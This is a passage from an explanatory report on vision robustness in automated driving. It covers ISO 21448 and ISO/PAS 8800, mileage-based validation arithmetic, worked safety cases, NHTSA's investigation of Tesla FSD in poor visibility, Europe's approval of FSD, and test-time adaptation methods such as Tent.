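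ISO acknowledges that such weaknesses could count as systematic faults, but treats them separately because they require different measures. Its examples of causes include a lack of robustness to varying sensor inputs or environmental conditions, which machine learning researchers would call distribution shift.

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, describes a hands-off driving function that works only on motorways. A perception component places the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby, so the car offers to take over steering and the driver accepts. The engineers rate the event S2, E2 and C2, for a total of 6. This makes the component QM under ISO 26262,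 on the reasoning that the driver is responsible for activating the function in the right place. Under ISO 21448, a severity and a controllability above zero are enough to require an assessment of the remaining risk. Abbaspour and colleagues object to the common belief that a QM rating settles the question of safety. The driver is supposed to catch the error but may not know where the function is allowed to operate.

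### From triggering condition to harm

ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which engineers call SOTIF. ISO published a provisional version in 2019 and the full standard in June 2022. The full version applies to every level of driving automation, from a car that only helps with steering or speed to one that needs no human, and adds a clause on what happens after release.

ISO 21448 describes an accident as a chain. A *functional insufficiency* is a weakness in the system that may lie dormant for years. It can be an insufficiency of specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign, or a performance insufficiency, such as a sensor's limited range. A *triggering condition* is a circumstance in the scene that activates the weakness and makes the vehicle behave hazardously. People come to harm if someone is in the way and nobody regains control in time. In one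 of ISO's examples, an automatic emergency braking system on a motorway misidentifies a road sign as a car and brakes hard. The system's poor recognition is the insufficiency, and whatever made the sign look like a car is the triggering condition.

The uncommon road sign resembles the unusual stop sign in the 2021 agenda of Hendrycks and colleagues, but ISO 21448 requires engineers only to find the particular gap, judge its risk and close the gap for one vehicle.

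ISO 21448 divides all the scenarios a vehicle could meet into four areas, according to whether the engineers know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian crosses in daylight, and tests show that the car stops | A pedestrian crosses in dense fog, and tests show that the camera misses them |
| Unknown | Nobody has thought of the scene, but the car would cope | Nobody has thought of the scene, and the car would fail |

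Engineers try to shrink both hazardous areas. Once they know the camera fails in dense fog, they can improve the system, make it hand control back to the driver, or restrict the function. Restricting the function narrows its *operational design domain*, the stated conditions in which an automated driving function is meant to work, such as motorways, dry roads or speeds below a certain limit.

If a system is restricted from operating in fog, it no longer has to see pedestrians through it, but it must be able to recognise fog. A network that does this from camera images can also be wrong, as the network in the Qualcomm example was about the motorway. The US investigation of Tesla's driver assistance also concerns whether a car can tell that visibility has become too poor for it.

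### How many miles would prove it

Engineers cannot write tests for unknown hazardous scenarios, but they can drive the car in ordinary traffic and count hazardous events. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how much driving this would take. They started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

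If fatal crashes occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of seeing none in N miles is e^(−λN). After N miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper confidence bound on λ is the rate at which this probability equals 0.05, which is −ln(0.05)/N, or about 3/N. Lowering the bound to 1.09 per 100 million miles takes about 275 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about twelve and a half years.

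Even then, a fleet exactly twice as safe as the average would usually fail the test. It would have an average of 1.5 fatal crashes in 275 million miles, and its chance of having none is e^(−1.5), or 22%. If the fleet has a single fatal crash, the bound rises to about 4.74/N and the required distance to about 435 million miles. The earlier miles may also no longer count after a substantial change to the software.

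An overall average can also hide a high fatality rate in rare conditions. If 1% of the miles are foggy, 275 million miles include 2.75 million in fog. Driving those without a fatality is consistent with a rate in fog of up to 109 deaths per 100 million miles, a hundred times the overall figure. Showing that fog meets the overall figure would take 275 million foggy miles.

Engineers therefore set targets for less serious events, which happen more often, and stage test scenarios instead of waiting for them to occur. Under ISO 21448, they define an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate derived from traffic statistics, and validation targets for showing that it has been met, such as an endurance run of a stated number of hours without hazardous behaviour. Abbaspour and colleagues give an example target of one undesired event per million kilometres. By the same formula, 3 million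 kilometres without an event would show with 95% confidence that a car meets that target.

Scenario testing reduces the amount of testing needed further. Suppose a car meets a pedestrian in dense fog once in 100,000 miles. If it passes all 3,000 realistic simulations of such a meeting, its failure rate per meeting is at most 3/3,000, or 0.1%, with 95% confidence. That scenario then contributes at most one failure per 100 million miles. The calculation depends on a correct estimate of how often the scenario occurs and on simulated fog that affects the camera as real fog does. It does not cover scenarios that the engineers have not identified.

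Driving distance and scenario tests therefore complement each other, and ISO 21448 has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios. *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, an ISO framework for scenario-based evaluation, applies only to limited-access highways, which have fewer scenarios to list than cities do.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO 21448 applies to functions that depend on sensing the surroundings, and most of its text isn't specific to machine learning. In December 2024 ISO published a 172-page companion, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). It covers safety-related AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, including uses outside ISO 21448 such as an engine controller tuned by a learned model. It addresses risks from wrong outputs of an AI element, systematic errors and hardware errors.

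The specification centers on an *assurance argument*, or safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers start with a claim about the vehicle, divide it into narrower claims about the AI component, its data and its tests, and support each of the narrowest claims with evidence. An assessor can then dispute a particular step in the argument.

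ISO/PAS 8800 also sets out safety-related properties of AI systems. Abbaspour and colleagues use three of them, robustness, reliability and fairness, to derive requirements for the motorway detector. For robustness, the detector must lose less than 1% of its accuracy when the satellite position is off by 5 metres, when the camera image is blurred or noisy, or in light to moderate rain or fog. For fairness, its accuracy must differ by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural roads.

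For reliability, Abbaspour and colleagues require at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. The detector must also produce a confidence score at least five times a second, or 180,000 scores in ten hours. If each score counted as a classification, a 1% error rate would mean 1,800 false ones. The two limits are compatible only if classifications are much rarer than scores, and the paper does not define a classification. They present the list of requirements as a proof of concept and chose the thresholds themselves.

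They also require the car to alert the driver and slow down if the detector's confidence falls below 0.80. This helps only if confidence falls when the detector is wrong, but the output probabilities of the network tested on ACDC did not reliably fall when it made errors.

ISO/PAS 8800 is most concrete about data. Developers must analyse how gaps in a dataset could lead to a violation of a safety requirement, specify countermeasures, and trace every data requirement to the safety requirement it serves. Testers must give every test case a pass or fail criterion. If the component meets its requirements in only part of its input space, the developers must report this to the engineers responsible for the vehicle, who can restrict its use.

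After release, the manufacturer collects data from the field, periodically re-evaluates the assurance argument and responds to new risks. If it retrains the model, it must validate and approve the new version before deploying it. Test-time adaptation is hard to reconcile with this rule.

"PAS" stands for publicly available specification. ISO publishes a PAS when a committee wants to issue guidance before there is enough agreement for a full International Standard, and must later convert the PAS into a full standard or withdraw it. ISO 21448 began as a PAS in 2019. Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, expected ISO/PAS 8800 by March 2024, but the committee's vote on the final draft ran until 16 October 2024.

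ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026 and abandoned two early projects for a new multi-part PAS. It now plans to replace the specification with a series of full International Standards titled *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 will define the vocabulary, Part 2 will set general requirements for any AI technology, and later parts will cover particular methods such as machine learning. In June 2026 ISO also began a technical report on applying the current specification to automotive use cases. ISO 21448 is due for revision as well.

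### A stop-sign detector, from requirement to test

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) is a worked example that applies the specification to a road-sign detector. Richard Hawkins is a safety researcher at the University of York, and the British Standards Institution (BSI) published the document with the UK government's unit for self-driving vehicles.

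| Level | What the engineers specify or show |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | No more than a set number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Detector | Finds a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, and places it within 1.2 metres of its true position |
| Network | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, over stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obscured signs and damaged signs |
| Data | Images for every viable combination of those conditions |
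| Test | Mean average precision stays at 0.90 or more up to a synthetic haze level of 0.5 |

The 80 metres come from the car's top speed and its braking distance on a bad road. A car braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, can stop from about 79 km/h within 80 metres. The 95% comes from the number of frames the car needs before it can act on a sign. Hawkins also sets a limit on false detections, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind.

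A detector that finds signs in a high percentage of frames may still miss an individual sign. Errors come in runs in fog, because fog that hides a sign in one frame also hides it in the next. A detector that misses 5% of frames would therefore miss five in a row more often than the roughly three times in ten million expected if errors were independent. A detector can also score 95% by finding the same nineteen of twenty signs in every frame and never finding the other one.

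Mean average precision combines the share of real signs that the detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box sufficiently. Hawkins requires developers to justify that a mean average precision of 0.90 satisfies the three requirements above it. This is not straightforward, because a detector that finds 90% of signs with no false alarms has an average precision of 0.90 but misses twice as many signs as the 95% requirement allows.

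The data requirement is even harder to meet. The listed conditions have 4 levels of rain, 4 of fog, 4 of glare, 3 of light, 3 of obscured signs and 3 of damage, which makes 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones. With 43 classes of sign, one image of each class in each combination would require about 74,000 images. The dataset in the example has about 52,000, and too few of them show heavy rain. The developers fill the gaps with synthetic fog from simple mathematical models and with rain and glare from generative AI, and they check random samples.

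The images come from German roads, but the car is meant for Britain and has a different camera. To close this domain gap, the developers delete signs that do not exist in Britain and argue that the two cameras have comparable performance and identical resolution. An assessor would want to know how they tested the claim about the cameras.

A separate team builds the verification data and adds extreme cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Hawkins considers fog especially difficult for this car's sensor, and the test must show that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The developers use DeepCert, which measures how much of a given disturbance a network tolerates, and find that the chosen model keeps a mean average precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

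In the safety case, the robustness result supports the claim that the network meets its requirement across the stated range of fog, which in turn supports the claim about missed signs. Hawkins does not say how a haze of 0.5 relates to "medium" or "high" fog, and he gives no human score for comparison.

If a haze of 0.5 means that a sign keeps half its contrast, the optical model behind Foggy Cityscapes can convert it to a fog density. At 80 metres, e^(−80β) = 0.5 gives β ≈ 0.0087 per metre, less than half the density of that dataset's thickest fog. By the usual convention this corresponds to a visibility of roughly 350 metres, and drivers regularly drive in thicker fog. The evidence would then support operation only in moderate fog. Hawkins suggests renegotiating the requirement so that the car operates only up to a certain level of fog. A safety engineer may write that limit into the operational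 design domain rather than try to raise it, as a robustness researcher would.

### SMIRK, a braking system with a veto

SMIRK is an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and runs in an industrial driving simulator. Markus Borg, Jens Henriksson and colleagues in Sweden published its complete safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), along with the code, so that others could inspect and reuse both. They followed AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a machine learning component is safe.

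Hawkins worries most about the car missing a sign. In SMIRK, the driver remains responsible for stopping, and the main danger is the car braking without cause. When the radar detects an object in the car's path, a neural network uses the camera image to determine whether it is a pedestrian. Before the car brakes, an out-of-distribution detector checks that the image resembles the training images.

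The detector is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar kinds of images better than unfamiliar ones, so a large difference between the original and the reconstruction suggests that the input is unfamiliar. SMIRK does not brake when this happens, which makes it a small working example of the conservative behaviour proposed in the 2016 safety agenda.

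Conservative here means leaving the decision to brake to the driver. If fog made an image look unfamiliar, the detector would veto braking just when a driver might also fail to see the pedestrian. Borg and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing a very narrow operational design domain, a rural road in clear daylight. In a driverless car, the same veto would be dangerous, and the designers would need a safer response, such as slowing down.

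The evidence for SMIRK comes from the same simulator as its training images. This evidence can show that the argument is complete and that each requirement has a test, but not how the network would perform with a real camera.

### Did the standards keep the research going?

Vision robustness research survived after 2021, possibly because carmakers needed it to satisfy these standards. The best evidence for this comes from a few funded programmes.

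KI Absicherung, a publicly funded German project on making AI functions in cars safe, ran from 2019 to 2022. Volkswagen led it, and the Fraunhofer institute IAIS was in charge of the science. The partners, who included carmakers, suppliers and universities, used pedestrian detection as their test case, produced synthetic training images, and tried to connect measurements on neural networks to a safety argument. KI Delta Learning, led by Mercedes-Benz, began in 2020. It studied domain adaptation, using "delta" to mean the difference between a known domain and a new one, such as another country, camera or season. In 2023 researchers from several of the organisations involved, including Manuel Schwonberg and Joshua Niemeijer, published a survey of unsupervised domain adaptation for segmenting road scenes.

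York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, funded by the Lloyd's Register Foundation, produced AMLAS in 2021. Developers use this method to work from safety requirements through data and training to verification and deployment. Hawkins was its first author, and his BSI example uses the same four criteria for data (relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness). York researchers also co-wrote DeepCert, a test from the same year. AMLAS and DeepCert supply much of the material in this official British example of how to apply ISO/PAS 8800.

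The dates suggest that the standards did not create the research. KI Absicherung began in the year ISO published its provisional SOTIF document, and both German projects had ended two years before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared. AMLAS also predates it. The industry's need for a way to approve neural networks probably led to both the projects and the standards, with some results then moving from one to the other. The Qualcomm paper and SMIRK are clearer examples of the standards' influence, since both teams set out to show how to apply them.

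The standards have influenced the benchmark work even less. Industry did support that research, since Toyota funded the ACDC road images, but researchers have since competed on mIoU, and neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 sets a threshold that a higher score would help a car meet. ISO explains in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, that AI has so many uses and changes so fast that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk. The document instead offers principles for an argument specific to each project. Its annex on typical performance metrics lists ways to measure performance but leaves developers to choose the target values.

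Defenders of letting each company set its own performance thresholds argue, with good reason, that a universal pass mark would be wrong for most vehicles. A mean average precision of 0.90 may be ample for a car that also has a map of every stop sign but far too low for one that relies on its camera alone. The drawback is that two companies can follow the same document with very different thresholds, and an outsider who sees only the claim of conformity cannot compare them. There is also no official test that a researcher with a better method for fog could pass. A particular company has to include the method in its own safety argument, where its value depends on whether fog is what limits that company's car.

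## The US investigation of Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles and do not need a regulator to accept their safety argument before selling them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, looks for defects afterwards. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) can detect when its cameras no longer have a clear view of the road. FSD steers, brakes, accelerates and changes lanes, but it is a driver assistance system, so the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary.

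### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. After four such reports, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 with the notice *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). In each case, a Tesla had crashed after entering an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One of these crashes killed a pedestrian on 28 November 2023. It involved a Model Y in Rimrock, Arizona, according to *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' mode now under federal investigation after fatal crash* in Tom's Guide. The evaluation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles.

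NHTSA first described the problem broadly, as a failure of the system's engineering controls to react appropriately to poor visibility. Its first set of questions to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (November 2024), still concerned how well FSD performed in such conditions. By 18 March 2026, NHTSA had narrowed the alleged defect to a failure of FSD's "degradation detection system" to recognise a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

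In 2026 NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, the last stage before it either drops a case or seeks a recall. The opening notice, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. Investigators were also examining six more recent crashes that might be related.

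The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have caused under-reporting. The count also can't be converted into a crash rate, because NHTSA did not yet know how far Teslas had driven with FSD engaged. It has since asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode.

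### What degradation detection is meant to do

Tesla's driver assistance used both radar and cameras until mid-2021, when Tesla began to drop the radar. Tesla developed the degradation detection system at that time and sent it to existing cars as a software update. The system has to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated, determine whether FSD can continue, alert the driver, and hand over control if necessary.

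The questions in NHTSA's letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, suggest that a trained classifier detects poor visibility. NHTSA asked for the size of the classifier's training, validation and test sets, the number of examples showing fog, glare or dust, and the score at which the classifier triggers. The letter names two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker".

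In the crashes that investigators had reviewed by March, the system either did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes of the same kind, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In its notice closing the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA listed glare and airborne obscurants as conditions in which the cameras' performance "degrades significantly".

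Tesla reported the Arizona death to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after the crash, and began developing an update to the system the next day. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The agency suspects that the updated system has the same fault as the original.

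In 2024, Tesla also made the "FSD Degraded" alert less conspicuous by changing it from red to yellow and removing its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made the change and what tests it ran on drivers' ability to notice the new alert.

### What a one-second warning leaves the driver

NHTSA has not published how many seconds before impact the alerts came, but the effect of a late alert can be calculated. Suppose a car is travelling at 65 mph, or 29 metres per second, towards a stationary vehicle in its lane, and the driver responds only by braking. An attentive driver might take 1.5 seconds to start braking, while American road designers allow 2.5 seconds for an unexpected hazard. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 7 metres per second squared.

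If the alert comes t seconds before the car would hit the obstacle and the driver takes r seconds to react, braking starts 29(t − r) metres from the obstacle. The speed at impact is then √(29² − 2 × 7 × 29(t − r)) metres per second. If the number under the root is negative, the car stops in time.

| Warning | Distance to the obstacle | Impact speed, 1.5 s reaction | Impact speed, 2.5 s reaction |
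|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 29 m | 65 mph | 65 mph |
| 2 seconds | 58 m | 57 mph | 65 mph |
| 3 seconds | 87 m | 34 mph | 57 mph |
| 4 seconds | 116 m | stops | 34 mph |
| 5 seconds | 145 m | stops | stops |

With a one-second warning, the car hits the obstacle at full speed before either driver brakes. Steering may be quicker, but only for a driver who can see where to go and has their hands near the wheel.

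The faster driver needs 104 metres to stop at 65 mph. If fog hides a stopped car until it is 80 metres away, an alert that waits for the car to appear will always be too late, so the system has to alert the driver when the fog appears. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise an obscuring condition after it first comes into view, and then how long it takes to alert the driver and hand over control. NHTSA also counts any crash in which FSD was engaged at any point in the 15 seconds before impact, during which a car at 65 mph travels 436 metres, so Tesla can't exclude a crash because FSD switched itself off or the driver took over at the last moment.

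### Knowing that it cannot see

Robustness benchmarks mostly measure accuracy under distribution shift, such as how many pixels a network labels correctly in fog. The defect NHTSA alleges is a failure to detect the shift. Tesla could fix it without improving how well its cars see in fog, as long as they recognised the fog early and gave the driver time to take over. A car with excellent average vision in fog would still have the defect if its vision sometimes failed without warning.

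Amodei and colleagues drew the same distinction in 2016, treating good performance on unfamiliar data and awareness of poor performance as two goals. NHTSA came to focus on the warning through defect law and a list of crashes. It asks for the measures a reliability engineer would use: the maximum distance at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and counts of correct, false and missed warnings. Its conditions also differ from those of the ACDC road images. In its letter, NHTSA defines reduced visibility as circumstances the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that wipers and headlights may deal with ordinary rain and darkness. Glare and dust, which feature in NHTSA's crashes, are not among ACDC's four conditions.

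A detector sensitive enough to catch every patch of glare will also raise false alarms. Suppose visibility is too poor for FSD in 20 of every 1,000 minutes of driving. A detector that catches 95% of those minutes and wrongly flags 5% of the others gives 19 correct warnings and 49 false ones. If engineers raise the threshold until it catches 70% and wrongly flags 1%, the driver gets 14 correct warnings and about 10 false ones. The driver has more reason to trust each warning, but the system misses six bad minutes instead of one. NHTSA has asked Tesla which updates since April 2023 reduced false detections and the unnecessary braking they cause, and whether those updates also led to more missed detections.

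A handover works only if the driver expects one. In its letter, NHTSA quotes fifteen public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", replying to a post that said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In another, Tesla wrote that FSD could drive in whiteout conditions. Tesla's defence is that the driver is responsible. It states in a footnote on its website that the system requires active supervision, and ABC News, in *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*, noted that the company had repeatedly said the system cannot drive itself. That defence assumes that a driver can judge what the cameras see. A driver with sunglasses and a lowered visor may see the road well enough in glare that blinds a camera, and so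 have no reason to suspect a problem.

### Cameras without radar

Musk publicly justified dropping radar in 2021 by arguing that radar and cameras sometimes disagree and that cameras are more precise, so Tesla would do better to improve its vision than to combine the two. The radar in its cars had poor vertical resolution. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described cars slowing for a bridge because the radar could not distinguish it from an obstacle on the road. Tesla also cites the scale of its data, claiming in one of the posts NHTSA quoted that its fleet drives half a million miles every three and a half minutes and that FSD can therefore react safely to rare scenarios.

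On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla described a newer answer to glare, "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the loss of performance that glare causes. This appears to mean giving the network the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture, in which very bright areas may lose detail. If so, it should help with glare unless the sensor itself has saturated, but it should help less with fog and dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked for the test results and asked which cars have the feature.

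One argument for radar in cars is that its waves pass through fog with little loss, because they are about 4 millimetres long and fog droplets are typically around a hundredth of a millimetre across. Sunlight does not dazzle radar, and radar directly measures the distance and closing speed of a vehicle ahead. Lidar also copes with a low sun better than a camera does, but it does not cope better with fog.

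A second kind of sensor would also help a car detect when its cameras are degraded. A car with only cameras has to judge from the images themselves whether they are bad, and a road where thick fog hides a vehicle can look much like an empty one. If radar detects a vehicle 80 metres ahead and the cameras do not, the disagreement is evidence that one of them has failed. Musk saw such conflicts as a reason to remove radar, but they are useful for detecting degradation.

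However, radar would not necessarily have prevented the nine crashes. Older automotive radars often ignore stationary objects because they cannot distinguish a stopped car from a sign or a bridge, and pedestrians reflect radar waves weakly. High-resolution radars, which are now common, do better. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技, in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), recounts earlier reports that Tesla engineers had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras and that Musk overruled them. It adds that he later conceded in a private message that high-resolution radar with vision would be better than vision alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available.

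Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" in its answers to the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. In July the agency demanded the related emails, meeting notes and test records. It has not described the document's contents further, and the title alone does not prove that Tesla knew its cars were unsafe without radar.

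Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer all 24 questions or face penalties of up to $27,874 a day. It can ask NHTSA to keep parts of its answers confidential. In October, the Digital Trends article *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described EA26002 as a current investigation.

### How Europe approved the same system

European law requires approval before sale. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in the Netherlands on 10 April 2026, three weeks after NHTSA upgraded its investigation. RDW used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation, an exemption for new technology that does not fit existing rules. Other member states may recognise such an approval individually, and a vote can extend it to the whole EU.

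Six days later the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels, wrote to RDW. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC asked whether RDW had known about NHTSA's concerns over degradation detection, what it had done about them, and whether it had tested the system at night. RDW had already warned in its approval statement that the European and American versions of the software are not comparable. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the European version recognises glare.

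The evidence for the approval soon came into dispute. *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Tesla had shown Swedish and Dutch officials its own safety statistics, which independent researchers called misleading marketing. A later Reuters investigation examined the "evidence dashboard" that Tesla offered to regulators. According to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts*, the dashboard compared FSD cars driven by Tesla's professional engineers with cars driven by ordinary owners. The FSD sample covered at most hundreds of thousands of miles, too few to compare crash rates, so Tesla used substitutes such as hard braking and horn use. In emails obtained by Reuters, Tesla disputed a €365,000 invoice for RDW's work, and RDW proposed a less thorough review.

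The Dutch transport minister, Vincent Karremans, denied that RDW had based its approval on Tesla's statistics, as Sterling reported in *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*. RDW gave a more qualified reply in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, writing that it had not relied solely on the manufacturer. It said it had checked how Tesla collected its data and had carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own over more than 3,000 hours, including in extreme weather. In April, RDW had called the system safer than other driver assistance systems, but it now called it "at least as safe".

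RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with no relevant incidents since the approval. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used, a clean record over that distance is consistent with up to 20 deaths per 100 million miles, about eighteen times the American average. The cars also drove it in spring and early summer, when the Netherlands has little fog and no ice. RDW requires Tesla to report monthly instead of annually, so the first winter's data should be more informative. According to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026), RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, so outsiders cannot check how it tested degradation detection.

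Regulators in other countries questioned whether FSD was safe on their icy roads, according to emails described by Gulf Times in *Tesla faces EU scepticism over automated-driving technology*. The Finnish agency Traficom (2026) assessed it, paying particular attention to Finnish conditions. Finland has since approved it, and in November Italy became the twelfth European country to do so, as Cook reported in *Tesla's driver-assist system wins provisional approval ahead of EU-wide vote*.

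Tesla has renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe and reduced how far it may exceed speed limits from 50% to 10%. Neither change concerns poor visibility. EU-wide approval needs the votes of 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote.

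## Models that adapt while they run

When a carmaker finds that its cameras fail in some condition, it normally retrains the software and sends a new version to its cars. Tesla did not begin such an update until months after the Arizona crash. Test-time adaptation could cut this delay to seconds. The car's computer changes some of the model's parameters as unlabelled images arrive, so engineers don't have to collect or label data first.

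Without labels, the computer can't directly measure whether a change has improved the model, so each method needs a substitute measure. Most of the failures below happen because the substitute improves while accuracy falls.

### Learning from rotated copies

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, used a task with answers that cost nothing. If a program rotates an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, it knows the angle, so it can train a network to predict that angle without any human labels. The network has shared lower layers and two upper branches, one that recognises objects and one that predicts the rotation. Developers first train both branches together on labelled images. In use, each new image goes through these steps:

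1. The program makes randomly cropped and flipped copies of the image, rotates them, and computes the loss of the rotation branch.
2. Gradient descent changes the shared layers to lower that loss, in ten small steps.
3. The network classifies the original image with the changed shared layers and the unchanged recognition branch.
4. The program discards the changes before the next image.

An online version keeps the changes and takes only one step per image, on the assumption that the next image comes from similar conditions. Sun and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the corruptions of ImageNet-C to small photographs in ten classes. Compared with a network trained on both tasks and then frozen, the online version often reduced the error by more than 10 points and never raised it by more than 0.2. On ImageNet-C, its accuracy was still rising on many corruptions after 50,000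 images.

The method works if changes that make rotation easier to predict also make objects easier to recognise. Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple class of models, provided the gradients of the two losses are correlated. On video frames, accuracy on dogs rose from 14.7% to 22.4%, but accuracy on aeroplanes rose by only 2.3 points, and the frozen network achieved that gain too. An aeroplane against the sky has no obvious right way up, so the network probably learned little about aeroplanes from the rotation task.

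### Tent: adapting by entropy

Because test-time training needs a special branch, it can't be added to a finished model. Tent, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs only the finished model. Its substitute measure is entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many classes and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. For a prediction that gives class c the probability p_c, the entropy is

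H = −Σ p_c log p_c.

Wang and colleagues had observed that low-entropy predictions are more often correct, and that damaged images produce higher entropy.

Tent changes less than 1% of a model's parameters, all in the normalization layers. For each channel of the network's internal signal, these layers turn x into γ(x − μ)/σ + β, where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift. Normally, μ and σ are fixed values from training. For example, fog might change a channel's mean from 10 to 6, its standard deviation from 4 to 2, and the value of one feature from 14 to 8. The feature's normalized value would then fall from +1 to −0.5 with the old statistics but stay at +1 with the new ones.

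One update works as follows:

1. The network computes μ and σ for each channel from the current batch of images (64 on ImageNet) instead of using the stored values.
2. It predicts a label for every image in the batch.
3. The program computes the average entropy H of these predictions.
4. Gradient descent changes the scales and shifts: γ ← γ − η ∂H/∂γ and β ← β − η ∂H/∂β, where η is a small step size.
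5. The next batch passes through the network with the new γ and β.

Tent had an average error of 44.0% on ImageNet-C, compared with 49.9% for a network that only recomputed μ and σ, and 50.2% for the best robust training method Wang and colleagues cite that used no extra images. It failed on a harder shift, in which a network trained on handwritten digits had to read photographed house numbers. Tent raised the network's error from 71.3% to 79.8%, while a domain adaptation method that could also use the labelled training digits had an error of 45.5%.

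### Why lower entropy can mean worse predictions

If a model choosing between "pedestrian" and "post" gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy of its prediction is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673 nats. An update that moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 lowers the entropy to 0.325 nats, whether the object is actually a pedestrian or a post.

The direction of the update depends only on which class has the higher score. If z is the favoured class's score minus the other's, the favoured class has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the derivative of the entropy is dH/dz = −z p(1 − p). At p = 0.6 this is −0.097, so gradient descent increases z. At p = 0.9 it is −0.198, so an image that the model is fairly sure about has about twice as much influence on the shared parameters.

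Tent can help because the more confident predictions dominate the update. If most of them are right, the new scales and shifts may also correct the predictions on doubtful images, but if most are wrong, as they probably were on the house numbers, the update spreads the error.

Raising a model's confidence can also increase its loss when the predicted labels stay the same. Suppose a two-class model gives its favoured class a probability of 0.6 on each of ten images and is correct on six. The usual training loss, −log of the probability given to the correct class, averages 0.673. If an update raises the favoured class's probability to 0.9, the loss becomes −ln 0.9 = 0.105 for the six correct images and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 for the four wrong ones, an average of 0.984. *MIRA* (2026), a paper on making adapted models better calibrated, shows the effect on ImageNet-C, where a network adapted with Tent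 had an average confidence of 52.0% in its top prediction but was right 42.7% of the time. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other artistic renderings, the figures were 58.3% and 41.8%. A method that raises confidence everywhere also weakens the warning sign called for in the 2016 safety agenda.

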